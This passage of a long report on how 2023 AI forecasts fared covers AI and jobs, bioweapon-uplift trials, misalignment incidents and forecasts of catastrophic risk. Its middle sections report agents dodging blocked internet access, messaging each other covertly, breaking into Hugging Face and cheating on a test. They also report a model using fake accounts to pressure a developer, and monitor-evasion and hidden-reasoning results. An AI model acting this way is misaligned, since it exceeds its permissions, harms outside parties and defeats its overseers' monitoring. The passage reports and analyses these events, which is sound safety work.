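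AI has created work too. Goldman estimates that employment in construction tied to data centres is 319,000 above its normal trend since 2022, Lichtenberg reports. The layoffs can't simply be subtracted from this figure, because it is an estimate, not a count, and the work ends when the buildings are finished. The jobs also suit different people. A graphic designer who loses a job in New York is unlikely to become an electrician in Louisiana. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that workers displaced by technology take about five weeks longer to find a new job, and that those aged 35 and over suffer most. Young people may therefore have more trouble getting a first job, and older people recovering from a layoff.

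### Pay and power

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2023 that AI would strengthen companies at workers' expense rather than make every job obsolete, and Gebru and colleagues warned about the concentration of power in a few hands. If they were right, AI might harm pay and working conditions even without reducing employment.

Pay has changed little so far. In the ADP records, base salaries followed similar paths in exposed and less exposed jobs. People who stayed with the same employer got slightly smaller rises in the exposed jobs, but the difference was tiny compared with the gap in young people's employment. Base salary leaves out bonuses and company shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed occupations. Across the economy, hourly pay rose 3% in the year to November 2026 while prices rose about 3.7%, so the average worker could buy less. AI is unlikely to be the main reason, because pay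 in the most exposed jobs has not fallen far behind pay in other jobs.

A stable average could hide pay rising in some jobs and falling in others. The economists Autor and Thompson, whose work Brynjolfsson and colleagues discuss, argue that the effect depends on which tasks a technology takes over. If AI does the simple parts of a job, the remaining work needs more expertise, so fewer people can do it and their pay may rise. If AI does the expert parts, more people can do the job and pay may fall. Wages also change slowly, and an employer that needs fewer people can stop hiring long before it would try to cut salaries.

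The Danish survey contains some of the most direct evidence on who benefits. At workplaces that encouraged chatbots, paid for them and trained people to use them, 19% of workers said they saved more than an hour a day. Chatbot users' pay did not rise, and 85% of them spent the time they saved on other tasks. Employers may have kept the gains, or workers may have overestimated the time they saved. Humlum and Vestergaard could not check whether profits had grown, because their data on firms' finances ended in 2022. Some workers did benefit. Chatbot users were more likely to change occupation, and those who did saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than other employed people's.

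AI may also make people work longer. Wilkins reports that ActivTrak, which sells software for monitoring staff, found that people who use AI work 90 minutes more a day than people who don't. Busy people may be more likely to turn to AI, so the comparison does not show whether using AI caused the longer hours.

None of these studies directly measures changes in bargaining power, such as workers becoming more afraid to ask for a raise. They also leave out many of the people Gebru and colleagues were most concerned about. Freelance illustrators who lose commissions are not on a company's payroll, and American and Danish employment records don't include people in other countries who label data for AI companies.

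## Whether the catastrophic dangers came on the predicted schedule

The two gravest warnings of 2023 covered different periods. Amodei forecast that sometime between July 2025 and July 2026, AI could fill in all the missing steps of a biological attack. Bengio expected superhuman AI in 5 to 20 years, or 2028 at the earliest, so his warning about loss of control could not yet be proved wrong. Neither catastrophe had happened by December 2026. But AI had gained much of the ability that both men warned about, and researchers had tested claims that senators in 2023 had to take largely on trust.

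### Planning an attack on paper

In January 2024 two organisations published trials that measured uplift by comparing people who had a language model with people who had only the internet. RAND, an American research institute, asked small teams to plan a biological attack. Expert judges found no statistically significant difference between the plans of teams with a model and those without. OpenAI gave research questions to 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. The biologists' answers scored 0.88 points out of 10 higher for accuracy with GPT-4, and the students' scored 0.25 higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. Both trials were small enough to miss a moderate effect.

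Models then improved quickly at the kind of knowledge Amodei had worried about. The Virology Capabilities Test, published in April 2025, consists of practical laboratory questions designed to be hard to answer with a web search. Virologists got 22.1% right on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model got 43.8%. In December 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, published results from tests of more than 30 models. It found that they now far surpassed PhD-level experts in aspects of chemistry and biology, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025).

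### Safeguards before proof

Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to add protections as its models became more dangerous. One tier of protections is for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic applied this tier to Claude Opus 4 when it launched the model in May 2025, although it had not determined that the model had this capability. It called the step "precautionary and provisional".

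Anthropic's tests no longer showed clearly whether its newest model could help someone acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) reports that in one test before the launch, people who used Claude Opus 4 wrote plans for acquiring such a weapon that scored about 2.5 times as high as the plans of people who had only the internet. Anthropic had dismissed the differences it found with earlier models but could not dismiss one this large. Even so, a good written plan does not show that its author could carry it out. Most customers would also never notice the protections, which made the model harder to steal and blocked a narrow range of requests.

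Such filters slow attackers down but don't stop all of them. The time AISI's testers needed to find a general way around the models' safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, according to the UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The testers still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

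### Novices in a laboratory

The best evidence on practical skill comes from a randomised trial in Massachusetts. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work on five tasks without guidance. Together, the tasks stood in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence, and the trial used a harmless virus. Half the participants had only the internet, while the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters off. The staff who assessed the work did not know which group each participant was in.

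The trial ran from June to August 2025, just as the period Amodei had forecast was beginning. The table shows the main results beside what experts and skilled forecasters had predicted.

| Measure | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Forecast for the three core tasks | 27% | 12% |
| Kept cells alive and growing, one of the core tasks | 68.8% | 55.3% |

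The forecasters expected AI to more than double the success rate, but it did not. Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the comparison is very imprecise. Hong and colleagues calculated that they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They therefore pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis afterwards, which makes it less convincing than the one they registered in advance. People with AI also tended to get further through each task, even when they did not finish it.

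A model that beats virologists on a test may do little for a beginner, who is less able than an expert to ask the right questions or spot wrong answers. The models in the trial often gave wrong answers on the task that required the most exact design work, and novices had little chance of noticing. Other skills are hard to learn from text. Someone who has never seen unhealthy cells will struggle to recognise them from a description, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

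The trial left out much of what an attacker would have to do. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials, and participants did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project. But the participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and the models are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body and one of the trial's two funders, advised on the design but had no authority over it.

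Amodei was therefore largely right about models' knowledge but wrong, at least at the start of his forecast period, about how much of it novices could use. Models improved a great deal during the following year, so the trial cannot show how much they could help a novice by July 2026. Trained scientists, who were not the main concern of Amodei's argument, can already get more out of AI. Researchers at Stanford used it to create a synthetic virus, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

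### What would count as losing control

Evidence about control is harder to define, because many kinds of misbehavior have nothing to do with a model escaping its makers' control. Researchers often stage situations in which a model has a reason to disobey. In such experiments, Anthropic found that leading models sometimes resorted to blackmail or corporate espionage, and it later reported substantial progress in preventing the blackmail. These experiments can reveal a dangerous tendency, but they do so in situations designed to prompt it.

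Real events matter more. The fear that Bengio and Russell described would gain support if a model acted against instructions without anyone arranging it, if it hid its actions, and above all if it kept going after people tried to stop it. Little of this was on record at the end of 2025. According to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), AISI had found that models could deliberately underperform when told to, but had no evidence of them doing so spontaneously or trying to copy themselves.

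By early 2026 the evaluation group METR was more worried. In February and March it studied agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small operations without permission, but could not have made them robust enough to survive a serious effort to shut them down.

### The Hugging Face break-in

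The most serious known incident began in May 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI agents that the company meant to keep apart found a way to leave messages for one another on an internal server. They also got onto the internet, although OpenAI had blocked their access. In July, agents that were stuck on a cybersecurity test used the message board to divide the work. Some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers. Others took over part of OpenAI's research network.

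No person told them to do any of this. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from those 198. Most of the agents already had the correct answer through cheating, but they carried on because they had read online that the test would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version did not check this, and the break-in did not improve their scores.

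The incident also gave evidence of instrumental goals. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected passwords and access that might help the group. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted a "GO" message. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has long worried about AI, called the events "exactly what has been predicted" in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), his response to an independent investigation.

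The record is less frightening in other respects. The agents were trying to score well on a test and showed no sign of a plan to survive or to harm anyone. Some refused to take part on ethical grounds, and a few sabotaged the transfer of private data. The agents also got in each other's way.

OpenAI's security team tried to fix the problem by rebuilding the server in early July. This happened to erase the message board, but the agents made another within days. An internal team had seen an agent using the board in late May, but the leaders who handled the repair did not understand its significance. After an alert on 19 July, OpenAI began stopping the tests, and it later locked away the model mainly responsible. People could stop the agents once they knew what was happening, but they took about eight weeks to find out.

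OpenAI's investigation gives some support to LeCun's view that engineers can make AI obey. The company found that the safeguards on its public products could make this kind of break-in more than 100 times less likely, and that its existing monitors would have raised an alert more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI has an interest in showing that the problem can be fixed, but by its own account it had not applied either protection to these tests. It called the incident a "warning shot" and paused part of its training.

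### Other agents on real systems

Anthropic and AISI also reported that models had attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests in 2026. The cases differ in how the models reached the internet.

| Who ran the test | Internet access | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Blocked, but agents got around the controls | Broke into systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| Anthropic, using tests built by a partner | Connected by mistake | Gained access to outside systems in four incidents |
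| AISI | Allowed on purpose | Took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs |

Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet connection. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* stresses that the models therefore got online because of a faulty set-up, not a decision to break out. That is fair, but it is a weaker excuse for the attacks that followed, because Claude Mythos 5 still attacked when Anthropic later edited one transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real.

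Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of 481 million transcripts that found no other case as bad as the four the company already knew about. That is reassuring about everyday use, but it makes the incidents look rarer than they were in the circumstances that matter, because few of those transcripts would have involved a model that was trying to attack something and had a route to the internet. Anthropic called the behaviour misaligned but narrow, since the models kept working on the exercise they had been given, did not hide what they were doing and sometimes tried to stop.

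AISI's case fits that description less well. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), Mythos 5 went beyond its task in ways that affected people outside the test, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one run it used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. Better training would be good news, but if the newer models had merely become better at recognising a test, their good behaviour would be weak evidence of how they would act elsewhere.

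Milder problems also turned up outside such exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) covers cases in which Claude ran commands on someone else's server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data without the required permission or payment, and evaded limits on its browsing. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic considered the effects minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the attacks reported over the summer. An employee who did these things would probably be careless rather than dangerous, but companies give agents huge amounts of this kind of routine work.

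Both organisations tightened their controls. AISI paused its riskiest tests, and by October it had restricted internet access and begun monitoring tests as they ran, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Anthropic built a system that blocks an apparent escape attempt, ends the task and alerts a person, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

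In September, METR's president, Chris Painter, testified about the incidents at a Senate hearing called "Rogue AI" (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Josh Hawley, who had taken part in the July 2023 hearing, chaired this one, and the senators now had actual break-ins to discuss.

### Low risk, for an uncomfortable reason

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk that misaligned actions by Anthropic's models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026 Anthropic raised the rating to low, though it thought the evidence could still support the earlier rating.

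The new rating depends on a chain of claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), including that the models probably lack strong abilities they are hiding, that severe and general misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that if it had, safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The last claim is modest, so if Anthropic is wrong about its models' intentions, most of the remaining reassurance comes from what the models cannot do.

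METR reached much the same view. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in October that the risk was probably low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the company's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They reviewed Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing.

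A judgement that a model is safe because it is not good enough at deception or sabotage must be made again for each more capable model. In November, METR reviewed how far Anthropic's models could automate AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

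### Models that are harder to watch

Developers watch an AI agent partly by reading the reasoning it writes down as it works, often using a second AI model to do the reading. In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to examine how this oversight could break down. AISI has since tested the properties that make monitoring possible. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

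*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), reports that, without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can miss a plan that the model does not need to write down. Recent models were also better at leaving out particular thoughts when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

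In another experiment, AISI told models to escape from a simulated enclosure while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest enclosures, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). AISI tested a pre-release version with its protections off. The monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complicated actions.

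These tests measure what a model can do on request, so they do not show that any model wants to escape. But OpenAI's best argument after the Hugging Face incident was that its monitors would have caught the agents by reading their reasoning, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that this method may work less well on later models.

Some of the people who build those models are more alarmed. Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for the November Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. The sources said that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, and that the models had been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests. They also said that some models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it. Some insiders thought researchers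 could solve the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models.

Because the sources were anonymous and outsiders cannot inspect the models, these claims carry less weight than AISI's measurements. But the sources have access that AISI and METR may lack, and an employee gains little financially from saying that the company's next product is too dangerous to sell. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

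### Why neither catastrophe has happened

People who wanted restrictions in 2023 can fairly point out that, within about three years, AI gained expert knowledge of biology and agents broke into computers on their own initiative. Their opponents can point out that nobody has died in an AI-made epidemic and that people regained control after every known incident. The two sides disagree about why the harm has not been worse.

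METR attributes the absence of catastrophe so far to models not yet being capable enough. If so, that absence is a poor guide to the next few years, because AI companies are working to remove that limit more than any other. Anthropic and OpenAI give more credit to safeguards, or at least to those they have added since the summer. In biology, Hong and colleagues' trial suggests that the practical work is a further obstacle. Very few people may have tried to cause a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that the danger was exaggerated from the start, and the narrow, clumsy goals of the agents that attacked Hugging Face are some evidence for that.

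Several of these explanations could be true at once, but researchers could separate some of them. A larger version of the laboratory trial, using late-2026 models, would show whether the practical obstacle remains when the AI is much better. On control, researchers would learn most from testing whether new models still behave well when they cannot tell they are being tested.

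## How AI harms compare with pandemics, climate change and recessions

In 2023, people often described the danger of AI by comparing it with familiar dangers. Hinton made one of the best-known comparisons on 5 May, when he told Reuters that AI "might end up being more urgent" than climate change. He called climate change a huge risk too and did not want to play it down. According to the South China Morning Post's *AI pioneer says its threat to world may be ‘more urgent’*, his reason was that the remedy for climate change is easy to name, which is to stop burning carbon, while nobody knew what to do about AI.

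Hinton was talking about urgency, but the headline on Daniel (2023), *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat*, presented this as a claim about size. His argument is a good case for AI safety research, and he wanted companies to spend as much on safety as on development. He did not think it justified a pause, which he called "utterly unrealistic". It is also a weaker case for urgency than it sounds, because people can know a remedy and still not apply it. The world's carbon emissions, for example, were still rising in 2023.

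The extinction statement released later that month named pandemics and nuclear war beside AI, but it gave no probability or date and did not claim that the three dangers were equally large. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's press release, however, put the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War". The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, drew a more modest lesson from Covid-19, that the public had paid no attention to pandemics until one arrived.

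### Harm so far and expected harm

*Realised harm* is damage that has already happened. *Expected harm* is the probability of some damage multiplied by its size. A 1% chance of losing 1,000 lives is an expected loss of 10 lives, although the actual number will be either 0 or 1,000. Few people think governments can ignore nuclear weapons just because they have killed nobody in war since August 1945.

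Many arguments in 2023 compared the harm one danger had already done with the harm another was expected to do. It was true that Covid-19 had killed millions and GPT-4 had not, but that did not answer people who feared a later system. Deaths from AI so far also cannot be projected forward, because, as the blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, there have been too few to show a trend, and any trend would describe current AI rather than the future systems people worry about.

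### What AI had done by late 2026

Four measures allow a more exact comparison of realised harm: deaths, economic loss, speed of onset and how far people can undo the damage. The death figures in the table come from the World Health Organization (WHO), and the other figures come from the International Monetary Fund, the World Meteorological Organization and the US government. NotPetya, often called the costliest cyberattack, was malware that Russia's military released in Ukraine in 2017 and that spread worldwide.

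| | Deaths | Economic loss | Speed of onset | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 | 14.9 million more than normal in 2020 and 2021 | World output fell about 3% in 2020; US unemployment peaked at 14.8% | Weeks | World output recovered in about a year |
| 2008 recession | No agreed count | US output fell about 4%; unemployment peaked at 10% | Nearly two years to peak unemployment | US unemployment took six more years to return to its earlier level |
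| Climate change | 250,000 extra a year, projected for 2030 to 2050 | No agreed total; weather disasters cost $4.3 trillion from 1970 to 2021, only partly because of warming | Decades | Carbon dioxide keeps the planet warmer for centuries |
| NotPetya | None confirmed | About $10 billion | Hours | Companies rebuilt their systems in weeks or months |
| AI, to late 2026 | No official count | No measured fall in output; US unemployment was 4.0% | Hours for a break-in, years for jobs | Mostly reversible so far |

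The WHO's climate figure is a projection, so it is already an estimate of expected harm. It covers only malnutrition, malaria, diarrhoea and heat.

On any reasonable count, frontier models have caused far fewer deaths than Covid-19, but the exact number is hard to establish. Families have filed lawsuits blaming chatbots for several suicides, and a full count would require deciding whether to include people killed by weapons that use AI to choose targets.

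To reach the other marks, AI would have to do the following:

- **NotPetya:** cause about $10 billion of damage in a single attack.
- **The 2008 recession:** raise US unemployment from 4% to 10%. In a labour force of about 170 million, that is roughly 10 million more people out of work. The 208,000 layoffs that companies had blamed on AI by October 2026 come to about 2% of that number.
- **Covid-19:** put about 18 million more Americans out of work, or kill about 20,000 people a day for two years.
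- **Climate change:** kill about 700 people a day, every day for decades.

AI may be closest to the first mark, though through many small crimes rather than one large attack. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* cites FBI figures showing that reported losses from cyber-enabled crime rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. That increase in annual losses is about equal to the damage from NotPetya. But reported losses had also roughly tripled between 2019 and 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT was released, so criminals clearly had other ways to increase losses.

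Unemployment is the measure on which AI would match past crises, according to a prominent forecast. Amodei predicts 10–20% unemployment by 2030, which would match the 2008 recession at the low end and exceed the Covid-19 peak at the high end. After Covid-19, employers recalled many of the workers they had laid off. They would have less reason to recall people whose work AI had taken over, so the same unemployment rate could do more lasting damage.

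### The tournament of 2022

The most careful attempt to compare AI with other dangers on one scale was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 and published the results in July 2023. Some of the 169 participants were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons or disease. The others were *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record of predicting events up to about two years ahead, mostly in politics and economics.

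Participants made their own forecasts, then worked in teams, wrote down their reasons and tried to persuade one another. The institute paid prizes for good reasoning. Because nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, it also rewarded people for predicting the other participants' forecasts. This method, called *reciprocal scoring*, assumes that careful thought leads people towards the same answer.

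The table gives the median forecasts for 2100 that Hadshar reported, having written up the AI results with the institute. The disease figures come from a separate survey of participants after the tournament.

| Cause and forecasters | Over 10% of people die within five years | Fewer than 5,000 people survive |
|---|---|---|
| AI, according to AI specialists | 12% | 3% |
| AI, according to superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |
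| Nuclear weapons, according to superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% |
| Natural or engineered disease, according to superforecasters | 1.8% | 0.012% |

The smaller disaster, the death of a tenth of humanity, would kill about 800 million people, more than 50 times the WHO's toll for Covid-19. The superforecasters thought AI was about half as likely as nuclear weapons, and about as likely as disease, to cause a disaster of that size, but five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. So the more sceptical group gave some support to the extinction statement's comparison, even though they thought extinction very unlikely.

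The table has no row for climate change, but its figures allow a rough check of Hinton's remark. With 8 billion people alive, the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction is an expected loss of about 30 million lives. Spread over the 78 years to 2100, that is about 390,000 deaths a year, somewhat more than the WHO projects for climate change. The AI specialists' 3% gives about 3 million a year. The comparison depends almost entirely on the probability of extinction, which nobody can measure. If the superforecasters' figure is 100 times too high, the expected loss falls to about 4,000 deaths a year, far fewer than the WHO projects for climate change.

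Both groups nevertheless gave AI the largest share when the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent extinction. That makes sense if AI risk receives little funding, since an extra dollar may achieve more there than on a larger, better-funded risk.

The specialists may not have been typical. About 42% of all the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a leading threat. Readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* noted that 51% of experts and 19% of superforecasters dropped out. The AI specialists' median forecast for extinction comes from only 29 people.

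### A survey of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a much larger survey, conducted in late 2023, of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Some questions concerned "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which is broader than extinction because it includes a future in which people survive but lose control of their fate. Each respondent to these questions saw one of three wordings.

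| What respondents gave a probability for | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI causes this outcome | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future AI causes this outcome | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI causes this outcome within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

These answers show that many researchers took the danger seriously, but they are inconsistent. Loss of control is only one way that AI could cause the outcome, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways combined, yet its median estimate was twice as high. Different people answered each question, but the groups were large, so it is more likely that the wording influenced the numbers people gave.

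Wording can matter far more than that. In a related study that Grace and colleagues describe, college graduates' estimates of AI risk were lower by a factor of nearly a million when they first saw the odds of some very rare events. The effect may be smaller among AI researchers, who are more used to numbers.

Only 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part, and those who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer. Such selection can matter a lot. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of around 50% to a similar question among an audience at Harvard, surveyed before a public event on AI and extinction.

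### Forecasts from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute put similar questions to a new panel in May and June 2026, but made the answers depend on how fast AI improves. In its slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In its rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work by then. The median expert gave these chances that AI would cause a disaster killing more than 10% of humanity:

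| By | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Experts attributed about two-thirds of the risk of such a disaster to AI in the rapid scenario and about 30% in the slow one. Some of the disagreement about catastrophe is therefore disagreement about the pace of AI progress.

The panel also considered a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance of happening by 2050, the median superforecaster 70%, and the public 35%. A single airliner crash could kill 50 people, but it would take ten cyberattacks as costly as NotPetya to cause $100 billion in damage. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from AI errors in critical infrastructure. Both experts and superforecasters thought that if such an event happened, there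 was an even chance it would come by 2035, so this is the forecast here most likely to be tested soon.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a much higher figure in September 2026. Supporting Coxon's warning, he wrote that the chance of AI killing everyone was "greater than 10 percent within the next decade" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He considered the risk from existing models low. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* reports that he was worried about superintelligence emerging from AI systems that improve themselves.

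Hubinger's figure is at least nine times the 1.1% chance of extinction by 2050 that AI specialists in the tournament gave in 2022, and it covers a shorter period. Nolan calls the figure close to the 10% that AI researchers gave in an earlier survey, but that comparison is misleading because the survey set no deadline and included outcomes in which people survive.

Other well-known figures are just as hard to compare. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives Amodei's estimate as a 10–25% chance of a catastrophic outcome, and its highest estimate is 99.99%, from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Some people who give these estimates mean extinction, and others mean the collapse of civilisation or loss of control over society. Hinton recently gave 10–20%, but told CNN that anyone who offers such an estimate is "just making a wild guess".

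### Why the groups disagree

More discussion does not seem to resolve the disagreement about AI risk. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main cause of the disagreement. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three did so because AI risk had begun to get attention from policymakers and the public after GPT-4.

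Both sides thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, but they disagreed about what would follow. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and thought it would remain hard to kill everyone on Earth. The worried group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived, and gave more weight to long theoretical arguments. It expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450. Their estimates of the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics.

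The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would bring their views closer together. One of the best was METR or a similar group finding that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning whether this had happened would, on average, narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2 points. METR concluded in 2026 that agents could start small unauthorised operations but not survive a serious effort to stop them, which only partly meets the participants' condition.

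Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) offer a less flattering explanation in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to embarrass them. In the tournament, those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety. That could explain why some of them dismiss the danger, but the causation could also run the other way, since people who already fear AI are more likely to read about its dangers.

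### How little anyone can check

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers, so the forecasters' records could be compared. The superforecasters had underestimated AI progress by more than the specialists, but across all subjects the two groups were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that accuracy on these questions had almost no relation to forecasters' estimates of long-run risk, so identifying the most accurate forecasters would not show whose view of extinction to trust.

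Even a perfect record on ordinary events would not show that a forecaster can judge rare ones. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* with two imaginary forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One reports it exactly, while the other never goes below 1%, even when the true odds are one in a million. Under a common scoring rule, it would take around 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure of the exact forecaster scoring better. A habit of exaggerating rare dangers could therefore go undetected. Under the same rule, the penalty for calling something impossible has no limit if it then happens, so cautious forecasters have a reason to raise their estimates.

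Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, wants employees of AI companies to warn the public without numbers, because people mistake a figure like Hubinger's for an expert measurement. But without a number, "serious risk" could mean one in three or one in 10,000. An employee of the forecasting site Metaculus argues in *a case for nuanced risk assessment* that stating probabilities makes forecasters accountable. This is true for forecasts about AI progress in the next few years, but much less so for forecasts about extinction.

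One of Rosenberg's sceptics thought the exact figure hardly mattered, since a 1% chance of losing most of humanity called for the same response as a 25% chance. That is probably right for cheap precautions, such as testing models before release. But a long halt to AI development would delay new medicines and cost a great deal of money, so it matters very much whether the risk is 0.01% or 25%, and these forecasts cannot establish which is closer to the truth.

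## Acting before the evidence or waiting for it

People who agree about the size of a danger can still disagree about when to regulate it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this timing problem the *evidence dilemma*. AI improves quickly, but evidence about its effects on society takes time to collect. Governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence.

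This wording is fairly neutral. The governments at the Bletchley summit commissioned the series, more than 100 experts contributed, and the writers made no policy recommendations. Bengio, who signed the pause letter, chaired the work. Kapoor, who criticized the letter, was one of the writers, and Narayanan was a senior adviser.

The evidence in that edition, published in February 2026, soon went out of date. Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that METR's figure for the length of task AI completes 80% of the time had reached three hours by April. Bengio and colleagues also judged that existing systems could not yet escape everyone's control. The Hugging Face break-in five months later provided evidence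 that nobody had in February, but it did not refute that judgment, since people regained control.

### The case for acting early

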